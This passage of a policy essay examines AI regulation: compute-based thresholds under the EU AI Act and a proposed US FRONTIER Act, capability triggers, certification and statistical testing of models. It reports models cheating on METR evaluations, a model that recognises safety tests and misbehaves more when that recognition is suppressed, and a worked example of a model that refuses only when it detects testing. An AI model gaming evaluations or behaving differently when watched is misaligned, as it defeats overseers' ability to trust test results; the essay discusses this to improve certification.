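The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train is in the EU's upper class but below the threshold in all three American measures. The EU's threshold is also less final, because under the Act developers can contest the classification of a model above it, and regulators can still designate individual models that fall below it.

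In the American measures, developers that meet the company trigger have duties beyond those that come with the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would require every developer above 10^26 to report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys. A large developer would also need a safety framework, a yearly audit and a listing on a federal register. A very large one would need continuing assessment by an IVO, a licensed private certifier.

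### Calculating training compute

A developer can estimate the compute for a planned training run with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 is approximate. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

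"Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model might have a trillion parameters but use 100 billion at a time, in which case N is 100 billion. If the developer trains that model on 15 trillion tokens, the result is:

C = 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just under the EU's trigger. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.02 × 10^25, which is over it. A developer planning to use that many could drop just over 2% of them and fall outside the class with practically the same model. The same model would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the American trigger.

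An inspector can check the developer's answer against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them 40% busy on average. They performed 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they would have passed 10^25 operations in about 29 days. If, according to the developer's records, the chips ran for 60 days, the developer should be able to explain the other 31 days.

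Electricity use provides another check, because the power company keeps its own record of it. Annex XIII of the AI Act allows cost, training time or energy use to be used instead of a direct count of operations. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, the 29-day run uses nearly 10 gigawatt-hours.

None of these methods is exact. With an error of 30% either way, the run of 15 trillion tokens could have used from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could therefore require developers to notify it whenever the upper end of the estimate passes the trigger. A notification takes little effort, so a few unnecessary ones would do little harm.

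### Compute after the main training run

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers now also use much compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The European Commission (2025) notes in its guidelines on general-purpose models that the AI Act's trigger uses cumulative compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) likewise adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run.

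Even then, the total depends on what the developer counts. Suppose the model above generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts after pre-training, and the developer trains it further on only the best trillion. Generating the attempts takes two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Learning from the selected trillion takes 6 × 10^23. Counting only the learning brings the model's total to 9.6 × 10^24, below the EU's trigger, but counting the attempts as well brings it to 1.16 × 10^25, above the trigger. The attempts are a necessary part of the training, so a regulator should require in writing that developers count them.

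A model also uses compute whenever it answers a question, a stage called inference. At two operations per parameter, a 1,000-token answer from this model takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model reasons for a million tokens first, the answer takes about 1,000 times as much compute and may solve a problem that the short answer could not. This isn't training compute, and a trigger can't easily include it because customers decide how long the model works after its release. It is better to test models with more reasoning time than ordinary customers buy, since a determined attacker may pay for it.

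Distillation creates a larger gap. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 500 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, then wrote 5 trillion tokens for a student with 10 billion parameters. There are three ways to count the student's compute:

| What counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
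| Also the teacher's writing | 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Also the teacher's training | 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The AI Act's preamble includes compute for generating synthetic data, which supports the middle count. Under that count, the student is still outside the class, even if it has learned most of what the teacher knows about virology. But the highest count would put every student of a frontier model in the upper class, including a tiny one that only corrects spelling. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, which treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute for it cost more than $5 million. This condition excludes the spelling checker, but as compute prices fall, it will also exclude increasingly capable students.

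### Why a fixed number goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) warn that such improvements would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. They argue for a global mechanism to pause AI training, so they have a strong interest in thresholds that last. They cite Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year (plausible range roughly 1.8 to 5.3).

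If efficiency improves threefold a year, an ability that once needed 10^25 FLOP needs about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the ability needs about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years and less than 5 × 10^22 after three, which is below the 10^23 that the Commission's guidelines use as a sign that a model is general-purpose. These rates describe average progress on general language tests, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability may fall faster or more slowly.

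On this reasoning, the trigger should fall. But the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed trigger covers more models every year, many of them no longer near the frontier. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gives the latest available count of models above 10^25 as more than 30. This figure is weak because the site got it second-hand and had reported 12 a month earlier. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the data, had already counted more than 30 in June 2025, so the true number at the end of 2026 is probably much higher.

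Whether to lower or raise the threshold depends on the purpose of the class. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it if the class is meant to cover all models above a fixed level of danger. But if the class is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, an increase in the number that qualify is a reason to raise it. The AI Act mixes the two purposes, since it regulates the models because of their risks but defines their capabilities relative to the most advanced models.

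A regulator that cares only about the leading models could use a moving trigger, such as one tenth of the largest known training run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the trigger would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The number of models in the class would stay fairly stable. But developers don't know the size of their rivals' runs, so the regulator would have to publish an updated figure regularly. Models would also drop out of the class as the largest run grew, even though they had become no safer. For mass-casualty risks, the trigger should therefore depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how it compares with the largest one.

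### Joint and alternative tests for companies

A developer falls into the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers, "large" and "very large", only if it exceeds both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A developer that spends $12 billion in three years, more than the top tier requires, but earns nothing would therefore be in neither tier and would have no legal duty to write a safety framework or admit an auditor.

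Such companies exist on a smaller scale. By spring 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no product, had raised about $3 billion. A company could also have a powerful model but little revenue if it used the model only in-house, for instance to speed up its own research. Outsiders see the least of what a model does when it is used this way.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but calls this a loophole. He would classify a developer as very large if it passed either test. His version would cover the research company with no revenue. It would also cover a retailer with $6 billion in sales that had spent only $400 million on AI and trained one model above 10^26, because the bill counts all gross revenue, not only revenue from AI. A test based on spending alone would be simpler. It would cover the research company,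 leave the retailer in the lowest tier, and make the definition of revenue irrelevant.

The bill's spending test counts the previous 36 months, so it reacts slowly to rapid growth. A developer that spent $500 million, $2 billion and $7 billion in three successive years would miss the top tier with a total of $9.5 billion, though its current spending would take it past $10 billion within weeks. Counting planned spending for the current year, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, would put the developer in the top tier sooner.

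The bill adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's own, which makes it harder to avoid the tiers by splitting a company up. But it defines an affiliate only in terms of control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary the developer owns directly. The wording is probably a drafting slip, since American laws normally cover both direct and indirect control. Even so, a developer just above $10 billion would have reason to test it in court.

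### Capability triggers

A capability trigger avoids most of the counting problems because it depends on what the model can do, however the developer trained it. King proposes adding one to the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would choose a set of rigorous benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and a model that scored high enough on any one of them would count as a frontier model. This would cover an efficient model, or one distilled from another model, that compute triggers miss.

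If failing any one benchmark is enough to fail a model, more harmless models will fail as benchmarks are added. Suppose there are ten benchmarks and each wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, about 40% of harmless models will fail at least one. As it added benchmarks, the department could raise the score at which each one flags a model, or it could treat a single high score as a reason for closer testing.

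Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability as the main trigger because testers can't look for dangers that nobody has thought of. They would instead have the regulator lower the compute trigger when a model reaches a given score on broad tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This keeps the early warning that compute provides and corrects for efficiency, but it relies on past models to predict new ones. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide which safeguards they need.

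Companies already use capability triggers in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021, which serve as a fixed baseline. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development.

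In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It had not found that the model had done so. A regulator could likewise impose duties once a developer can't show that a dangerous ability is absent. Waiting for proof that the ability is present would leave the public exposed while testers debated the evidence.

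The weakness of company thresholds is that a company can change them without outside approval. About a week before it applied those safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. There were arguments for each change. For instance, almost no company can stop a skilled spy on its own staff.

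Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have 30 days to publish a justification after making a significant change to its framework. By then it might already have released a model under the new version. A better rule would require the developer to give notice before the change takes effect and to report its current models' results under both the old and new thresholds. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the regulator should ask what the developer has learned that makes the model safer than it first seemed.

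### When the measurement fails

METR, a non-profit organization that tests how well AI models work on their own, publishes a measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need for the task. In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

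The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If a law placed models in the upper class at 40 hours, about one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under the strictest scoring and far above it under the other two methods. Averaging the three figures would not help, because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting it as success means the test partly measures how well the model cheats.

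A law that uses such a trigger should fix the scoring rule before anyone runs the test, or each side will argue for the rule that suits it. It should also have a rule for invalid results, and the safer one is to keep the model in the upper class until the developer or an evaluator produces a valid measurement. This gives developers a reason to train models that don't cheat, but it also rewards developers whose models hide their cheating well, so evaluators would have to read a sample of the model's work as well as its scores.

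### Who can change the number

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It can raise or lower them, and can add benchmarks and other indicators. It would make these changes by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that needs no new law but has legal limits.

Pressure to use this power has been building since 2025. That July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. In October, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on compute thresholds, high-impact capabilities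 and a model's reach. The Commission could draw on this technical work if it wants to do more than change the threshold.

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarizes an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which are the other ways of identifying dangerous models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold and that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

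The Commission does not appear to have acted since. Its online copy of Article 51 still gave 10^25 on 23 November 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities and incidents to the Act's advisory forum in mid-November, but mentions no change to the threshold. The delay helps developers somewhat, because they can plan a training run without worrying that the threshold will change partway through. It also spares the Commission a difficult choice, because the governments that want change have asked for a higher threshold, while efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

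Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending figures but never lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the figures at least every two years, publish the reasons for each decision, and give at least 180 days' notice of an increase.

A reasonable argument for this is that an agency able to lower its own triggers can extend its power to thousands of companies that Congress never meant to regulate. Congress could still lower the triggers itself, but a dangerous model might appear before a new law passes.

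The bill also gives the Under Secretary instructions that can't be met by only raising the figures. Each figure must be at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must take account of gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Suppose the bill became law and efficiency improved threefold a year. By the first compulsory review, an ability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10^25. The Under Secretary could find that the trigger was nine times too high and publish that finding, but would have no power to lower the trigger. King wants the Under Secretary to be able to move it in both directions. If Congress fears that the agency would expand too far, it could set a floor, for example at 10^24, and let the Under Secretary move the trigger freely above it.

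### A procedure for revising a trigger

A regulator needs evidence about models on both sides of its trigger. If it tests only those above, it will learn when the number is too low but never when it is too high. Four indicators would cover most of what it needs:

| Indicator | Reason to lower the trigger | Reason to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Least compute with which any model has reached the dangerous score | It approaches or falls below the trigger | It stays far above the trigger |
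| Tests of a random sample of models just below the trigger | Some are dangerous | None comes close |
| Tests of a random sample of models just above the trigger | Many are dangerous | Almost none is dangerous |
| Defences outside the developer's control, such as screening of DNA orders | They weaken | They improve, so attackers need a more capable model |

The interval between reviews should depend on the speed of the drift. The regulator in the opening example set its trigger at a third of the least compute that had produced a dangerous score. That margin lasts 12 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and a little over seven months if it improves sixfold. Reviews every six months would be frequent enough in either case, provided a lower trigger takes effect quickly. With reviews every two years, efficiency could improve ninefold or 36-fold between reviews.

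Suppose that at one review the regulator learns of a model that scored 125 out of 200 after only 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, which is below the old trigger of 10^25. The regulator designates that model individually and applies the same margin as before, which gives a new trigger of about 2.7 × 10^24. If a discovery like this comes between scheduled reviews, it should start a new review immediately.

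Lowering the trigger will bring in many harmless models, so the first requirement for each model should be light. Suppose the lower trigger covers 200 models a year instead of 40. A full assessment of each at $2 million would cost $400 million. If each model first takes a $50,000 screening test and 15 need a full assessment, the total is $40 million. The screening test will miss some dangerous models. The regulator should fully assess a few of the models that pass to estimate how many are dangerous.

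Raising the trigger too far is worse than lowering it too far, because a dangerous model may then reach the public without extra tests, while a trigger that is too low only makes developers of harmless models pay for some. The regulator should therefore lower the trigger if it finds even one dangerous model below it, but raise it only after two reviews in a row give consistent evidence for doing so. It should publish its evidence each time.

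A regulator can fix some failures only by changing the measure, as Bommasani and colleagues point out. Changing the royalty in the Audio Home Recording Act, for example, would not have brought MP3 players under the Act, because its definition of covered devices excluded them. To check whether compute is also becoming the wrong measure, a regulator can rank models by compute and by their scores on dangerous tasks. Suppose that, of 30 models, only four of the ten with the most compute are also among the ten most dangerous. Chance alone would produce three or four, so a compute threshold, whether 10^25 or any other number, would be almost useless for choosing which models to examine.

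## Certifying a model or a developer

A trigger only decides which models a certifier examines. Customers, courts and the public see the resulting certificate, and many will take it to mean that the model is safe. Whether they are right depends on what the certifier examined and how much evidence it had.

### What a certificate can cover

American aviation regulators issue separate certificates for an aircraft's design, the manufacturer's production system, each finished aircraft and the pilot. An AI regulator can similarly certify one version of a model, a system in use, a developer's safety process or a person responsible for safety.

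| Object | What the public learns | What the public doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | This version met the standard when the certifier tested it | How the next version behaves, or this one with new tools |
| Deployed system | The product met the standard in its stated use | Whether the same model is safe in another product |
| Developer's safety process | The company has sound procedures and follows them | Whether any particular model is safe |
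| Responsible person | A competent person answers for the decision | Whether the decision was right |

If a bank offers a chatbot built on a certified model, customers may assume that an expert has checked the chatbot's financial advice, even if the certifier checked only that the model refuses to help with weapons. A public register would reduce such misunderstandings if each entry listed the exact version, the standard, the date and any conditions.

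Certifying people is common in finance. British banks need regulators' approval to appoint people to certain senior jobs, and each appointee has a written statement of responsibilities. An AI regulator could require the same for whoever approves a model's release. After a failure, it would then be harder for managers to claim that someone else was in charge, though the requirement would not make the model safer.

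### When the EU requires an outside assessment

The EU's conformity assessment is the most detailed existing procedure for checking AI before sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the developers of most systems on the Annex III list, including those that sort job applications or score exams, assess their own products. Standard Intelligence, a vendor, summarizes the three checks they must make. The company's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting products) must meet the AI Act's rules, its technical documentation must show that the AI system meets the requirements, and its actual design and monitoring must match that documentation. No outside body has to approve the assessment, so the public gets the company's own declaration rather than a certificate.

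The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces. Their developers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied either harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need an assessment by a notified body, a certifier that an EU member state has approved. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority takes the notified body's place.

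AI inside a product is assessed through the procedure in that product's own safety law, so a surgical robot gets one assessment that covers both that law and the AI Act. The July amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), confirm that a manufacturer does not need a notified body merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, it may do so, provided it also applies standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

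General-purpose models need no such certificate, because Article 43 covers only high-risk systems. If a firm uses a frontier model in software for sorting emergency patients, the firm must assess the software, but nobody has to certify the model. Because the firm may know little about how the model works, the Act requires it to agree in writing with the model's developer on the information and technical access it needs to comply.

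The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of Annex III without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

### From application to decision

Suppose a company that makes software to identify people on stadium cameras has to use a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it chooses one and submits its technical documentation, a description of its quality management system, and a written declaration that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. Without this declaration, the company could apply to several bodies at once and keep the most lenient answer. It might still try a second body after a refusal, but notified bodies must report refusals to the national authority responsible for them, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45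 Information Obligations of Notified Bodies*.

The notified body then compares the company's procedures and documents with the Act's requirements. It gets full access to the company's training and testing data when it needs this for its task. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if the company's tests are unsatisfactory, it must run its own. A company that had tested its software only on clear, front-facing photographs could expect new tests with dark footage of a crowd.

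The notified body may request access to the trained model itself only after exhausting all other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for the request. This restriction protects trade secrets and does little harm with face-recognition software, whose mistakes usually show up in tests, but it would be a poor rule for a frontier model that may behave differently during a test than in use.

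If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate and can attach conditions, such as a minimum camera resolution. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons. When the fault is in the training data, the company has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining a frontier model under a similar rule would be very expensive, so developers would want a certifier to examine the data before the main training run.

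After the certification decision, the notified body audits the company periodically. It can also visit the places where the company designs and tests its software, and run further tests on certified systems. The audits cover the quality management system, so the procedure certifies the company's process as well as its product.

### Changes, suspension and withdrawal

Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate can last up to four years for a system on the Annex III list and up to five years for AI in a product. Each renewal requires a reassessment. A four-year certificate issued on 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, could have stayed valid until the end of November 2026. By then, people would have much better tools for deceiving the system, even if its software had not changed.

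A substantial modification requires a new assessment, even if the old certificate has not expired. The Act's preamble, reproduced on DATUREX's website, lists as examples a new operating system, a new software architecture and a new intended purpose. The company must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a full assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

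Software that keeps learning after its sale does not need a new assessment for changes the developer specified in advance and included in the original assessment. The stadium software could adjust to the lighting within a range the notified body had already examined, but it could not start judging whether fans looked angry, because that would be a new purpose.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a change escapes review. During development, Boeing changed a flight-control program so that it could move part of the tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. The officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how far the program's role had grown, and the pilots' manuals left the program out. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

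Frontier developers change their products much more often than aircraft makers do, so a full assessment after every change would be impractical. A regulator could match the response to the change:

| Change | Possible response |
|---|---|
| New layout or minor correction | Record it for the next audit |
| New tool, such as access to a customer's email | Test the model with the tool before release |
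| Further training | Repeat the tests for dangerous abilities |
| Weaker safeguard or new high-risk use | New assessment |

Small increases in risk can add up across one model's updates, as they do across an industry's releases. The certifier should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally examined.

When a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body sets a deadline for the company to correct the fault. If the company misses it, the body can restrict, suspend or withdraw the system's certificate, and must give reasons. Withdrawal is a strong sanction against a model that runs only on the developer's computers, because the developer can switch it off everywhere. Withdrawal has much less effect on a model with downloadable weights, so a certifier should be stricter before the weights are released. A government needs separate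 legal powers to order an emergency suspension.

### Late standards and the new dates

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and secure, but leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. A developer that follows one gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that the law treats its system as compliant unless public authorities prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*. Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but a developer that followed one would gain the presumption, not a certificate.

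The standards were late. In May 2023 the Commission asked the two European bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, to adopt them by April 2025. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the duties for Annex III systems were due to begin, and the bodies expected to deliver in the second half of that year. Companies would have had little or no time to apply the standards, and without them, every biometric developer would have needed a notified body. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that approve and supervise notified bodies.

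The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because, according to the European Union, the standards and authorities were late. The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286, on quality management, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. It covers how a company works and does not replace technical standards for the product, so a biometric developer could not avoid a notified body by applying it alone. The cybersecurity standard is still a draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027, which would leave developers less than 11 months to apply it.

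Normally the standards bodies' national members comment on a draft and later hold a formal vote. To save time, the bodies will publish without that vote if the first round is positive, and address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A developer could therefore gain the presumption of conformity by following a standard with a flaw that experts had already pointed out. The Commission can respond by listing the standard with a restriction on the faulty part. A biometric developer would then need a notified body for that part.

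Under the transitional rule, a company that sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company with an inaccurate hiring tool could therefore avoid an assessment by not improving the tool. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

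### How many trials a certifier needs

Even a good standard needs a pass mark, and the pass mark determines how much testing is enough. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* each time someone asks for one. If the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A certifier who wants to be 95% confident looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

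(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
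|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

By this standard, a test of 1,000 requests with a pass mark of 999 refusals is too short to show that a model's failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests could have a true failure rate of 4.7 in 1,000. If the regulator derived the pass mark from a risk limit, the real risk could be nearly five times that limit.

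A strict test also rejects some good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than a limit of 1 in 1,000, has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. The certifier should let the developer of a rejected model take a longer test, but not repeat the same test until the model passes. A model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Developers should therefore have to register every attempt before it starts.

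Large tests are practical only if a computer can mark the answers. If an expert spends two minutes on each of 3 million answers, the work takes 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person. An automatic marker is much faster but makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of the dangerous answers, the certifier needs 3,750 trials in which the marker finds no dangerous answer, instead of 3,000.

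### Attackers, narrow tests and models that recognise a test

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A certifier could reach 3,000 trials by writing 30 questions and rewording each one 100 times. If the model nearly always treats versions of the same question alike, the test contains little more information than 30 trials, which would give an upper bound of about 10%.

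However, *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites earlier research in which small changes of format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. A certifier who uses only one format may therefore miss many failures. Leaving a language out of the test can also hide failures. If 1% of real requests are in that language and the model fails on half of them, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5%, even if it never failed in testing.

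Attackers cause more trouble because they don't choose their requests at random. They learn from each refusal, and once they find a wording that works, they can reuse it or post it online. A model that fails on one random request in a million could then fail almost every time for anyone who has read the post. The certifier should measure how much skilled effort it takes to break the safeguards, for example by paying ten experts to try for a week each. If none of them succeeds, that is useful evidence, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

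More trials don't solve the problem if the model can recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, it misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

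Suppose a model recognises 99% of test requests as tests and always refuses them, but helps with 2% of the dangerous requests it treats as real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.02%, so it has about a 55% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it treats every real request as real, its failure rate after release is 2%, which is 20 times the 0.1% rate that the test appears to rule out.

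Certifiers can make their tests more realistic by using past requests from real users, with personal details removed. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, and look inside the model for signs that it detects when it is being tested. Looking inside the model requires access to its weights, so a certifier of frontier models should have that access from the start.

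### What *Bounding the Black Box* adds

Levy and Perl propose a method that separates the political choice from the technical one. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer then checks whether the system stays within that rate under those conditions, using two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, neither of which needs access to the system's internal workings. Another tester can repeat the check and contradict the certificate, which is harder to do with a description of the company's procedures.

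RoMA starts from one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly different copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records how confident the AI system is in its strongest wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. Suppose the scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a score of 0.40 or more would cause a mistake. That threshold is four standard deviations above the average, so a mistake would occur about three times in 100,000. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

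Researchers previously tested RoMA on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, where an exact calculation is possible. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test of language models with typing errors, RoMA's estimates of how often the models would remain correct were 94.44% (the true figure was 94.61%) and 93.94% (the true figure was 93.84%).

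These results are good, but they are far less precise than the paper's main example requires. Levy and Perl describe how a regulator could certify an automatic emergency brake at one failure in a billion hours and divide that allowance among glare, scratched lenses and electronic noise. They do not test a real brake or report a failure rate. The larger error in the language test, 0.17 percentage points, is 1.7 million times one in a billion. The bell curve is also hardest to check in the tail, where it matters most, because a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the average and a sample of ordinary size contains nothing that far out.

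The margin for sampling error also causes difficulty. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for almost any data but gives conservative estimates. They note that a developer can use it to work out the required sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million a second.

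gRoMA also starts only from photographs that the system has already classified correctly. A brake that overlooked 5% of pedestrians in clear conditions could still get an excellent score on the other 95%, so a certifier would have to measure ordinary accuracy separately.

Levy and Perl's method does not cover malicious attacks, fairness or conditions outside the agreed range. They concede that it can miss a rare but catastrophic weakness, and that language models often fail the bell-curve check when the inputs contain typing errors, which voids the formal guarantee. The method could therefore help with cameras and other sensors at modest failure rates, but it cannot yet certify that a frontier model won't help someone make a weapon.

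### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI system, the developer states its main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. The certifier then looks for weak points in the argument.

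A developer might claim that releasing its model would raise the risk of a biological attack by no more than an agreed amount. It could support this with evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests, that its monitoring would catch a user who got past the refusals, and that the weights would be hard to steal. A fixed test covers only the refusals, but a certifier reviewing the safety case can also ask how quickly staff would act on an alert and whether the same trick would defeat both the refusals and the monitoring.

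Fixed tests still have advantages over safety cases. Two certifiers who run the same test should get similar results, a small company can afford it, and the regulator can compare one model with another. A safety case takes skilled people weeks to review, and a developer that writes well can make a weak argument look convincing. The conclusion of a safety case also depends on several claims all being true. If there are five independent claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion.

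The Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. The risk of assuming safety is greatest when the developer writes the safety case and everyone involved wants it to succeed. A regulator can reduce this risk by assigning a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and by publishing as much of the exchange as security allows.

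A regulator should require both fixed tests and a safety case for frontier models. The tests set a minimum that no argument can replace, and the safety case covers dangers the tests leave out. For an ordinary high-risk system, such as exam-scoring software, fixed tests and good records of mistakes will usually be enough.

### Certifying the process or the product

Nguyen and colleagues advise certifiers to approve processes and continuous monitoring instead of "snapshots", such as one model's score on one benchmark, because models change so quickly. They also want a new standards body to state openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. Certifying the process makes sense for a developer that updates its model every week, because a good procedure for checking updates protects customers each time, while a certificate for last month's version is of little use to them.

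A sound process can still produce a dangerous model. Suppose ten developers each produce four dangerous versions a year, and their certified processes catch 95% of them before release. Two dangerous versions would still reach the public every year, even though every developer held a valid certificate. A process also works best on dangers that its designers expected. If a new model is the first that can plan a cyberattack unaided, procedures written for weaker models may not test for that ability.

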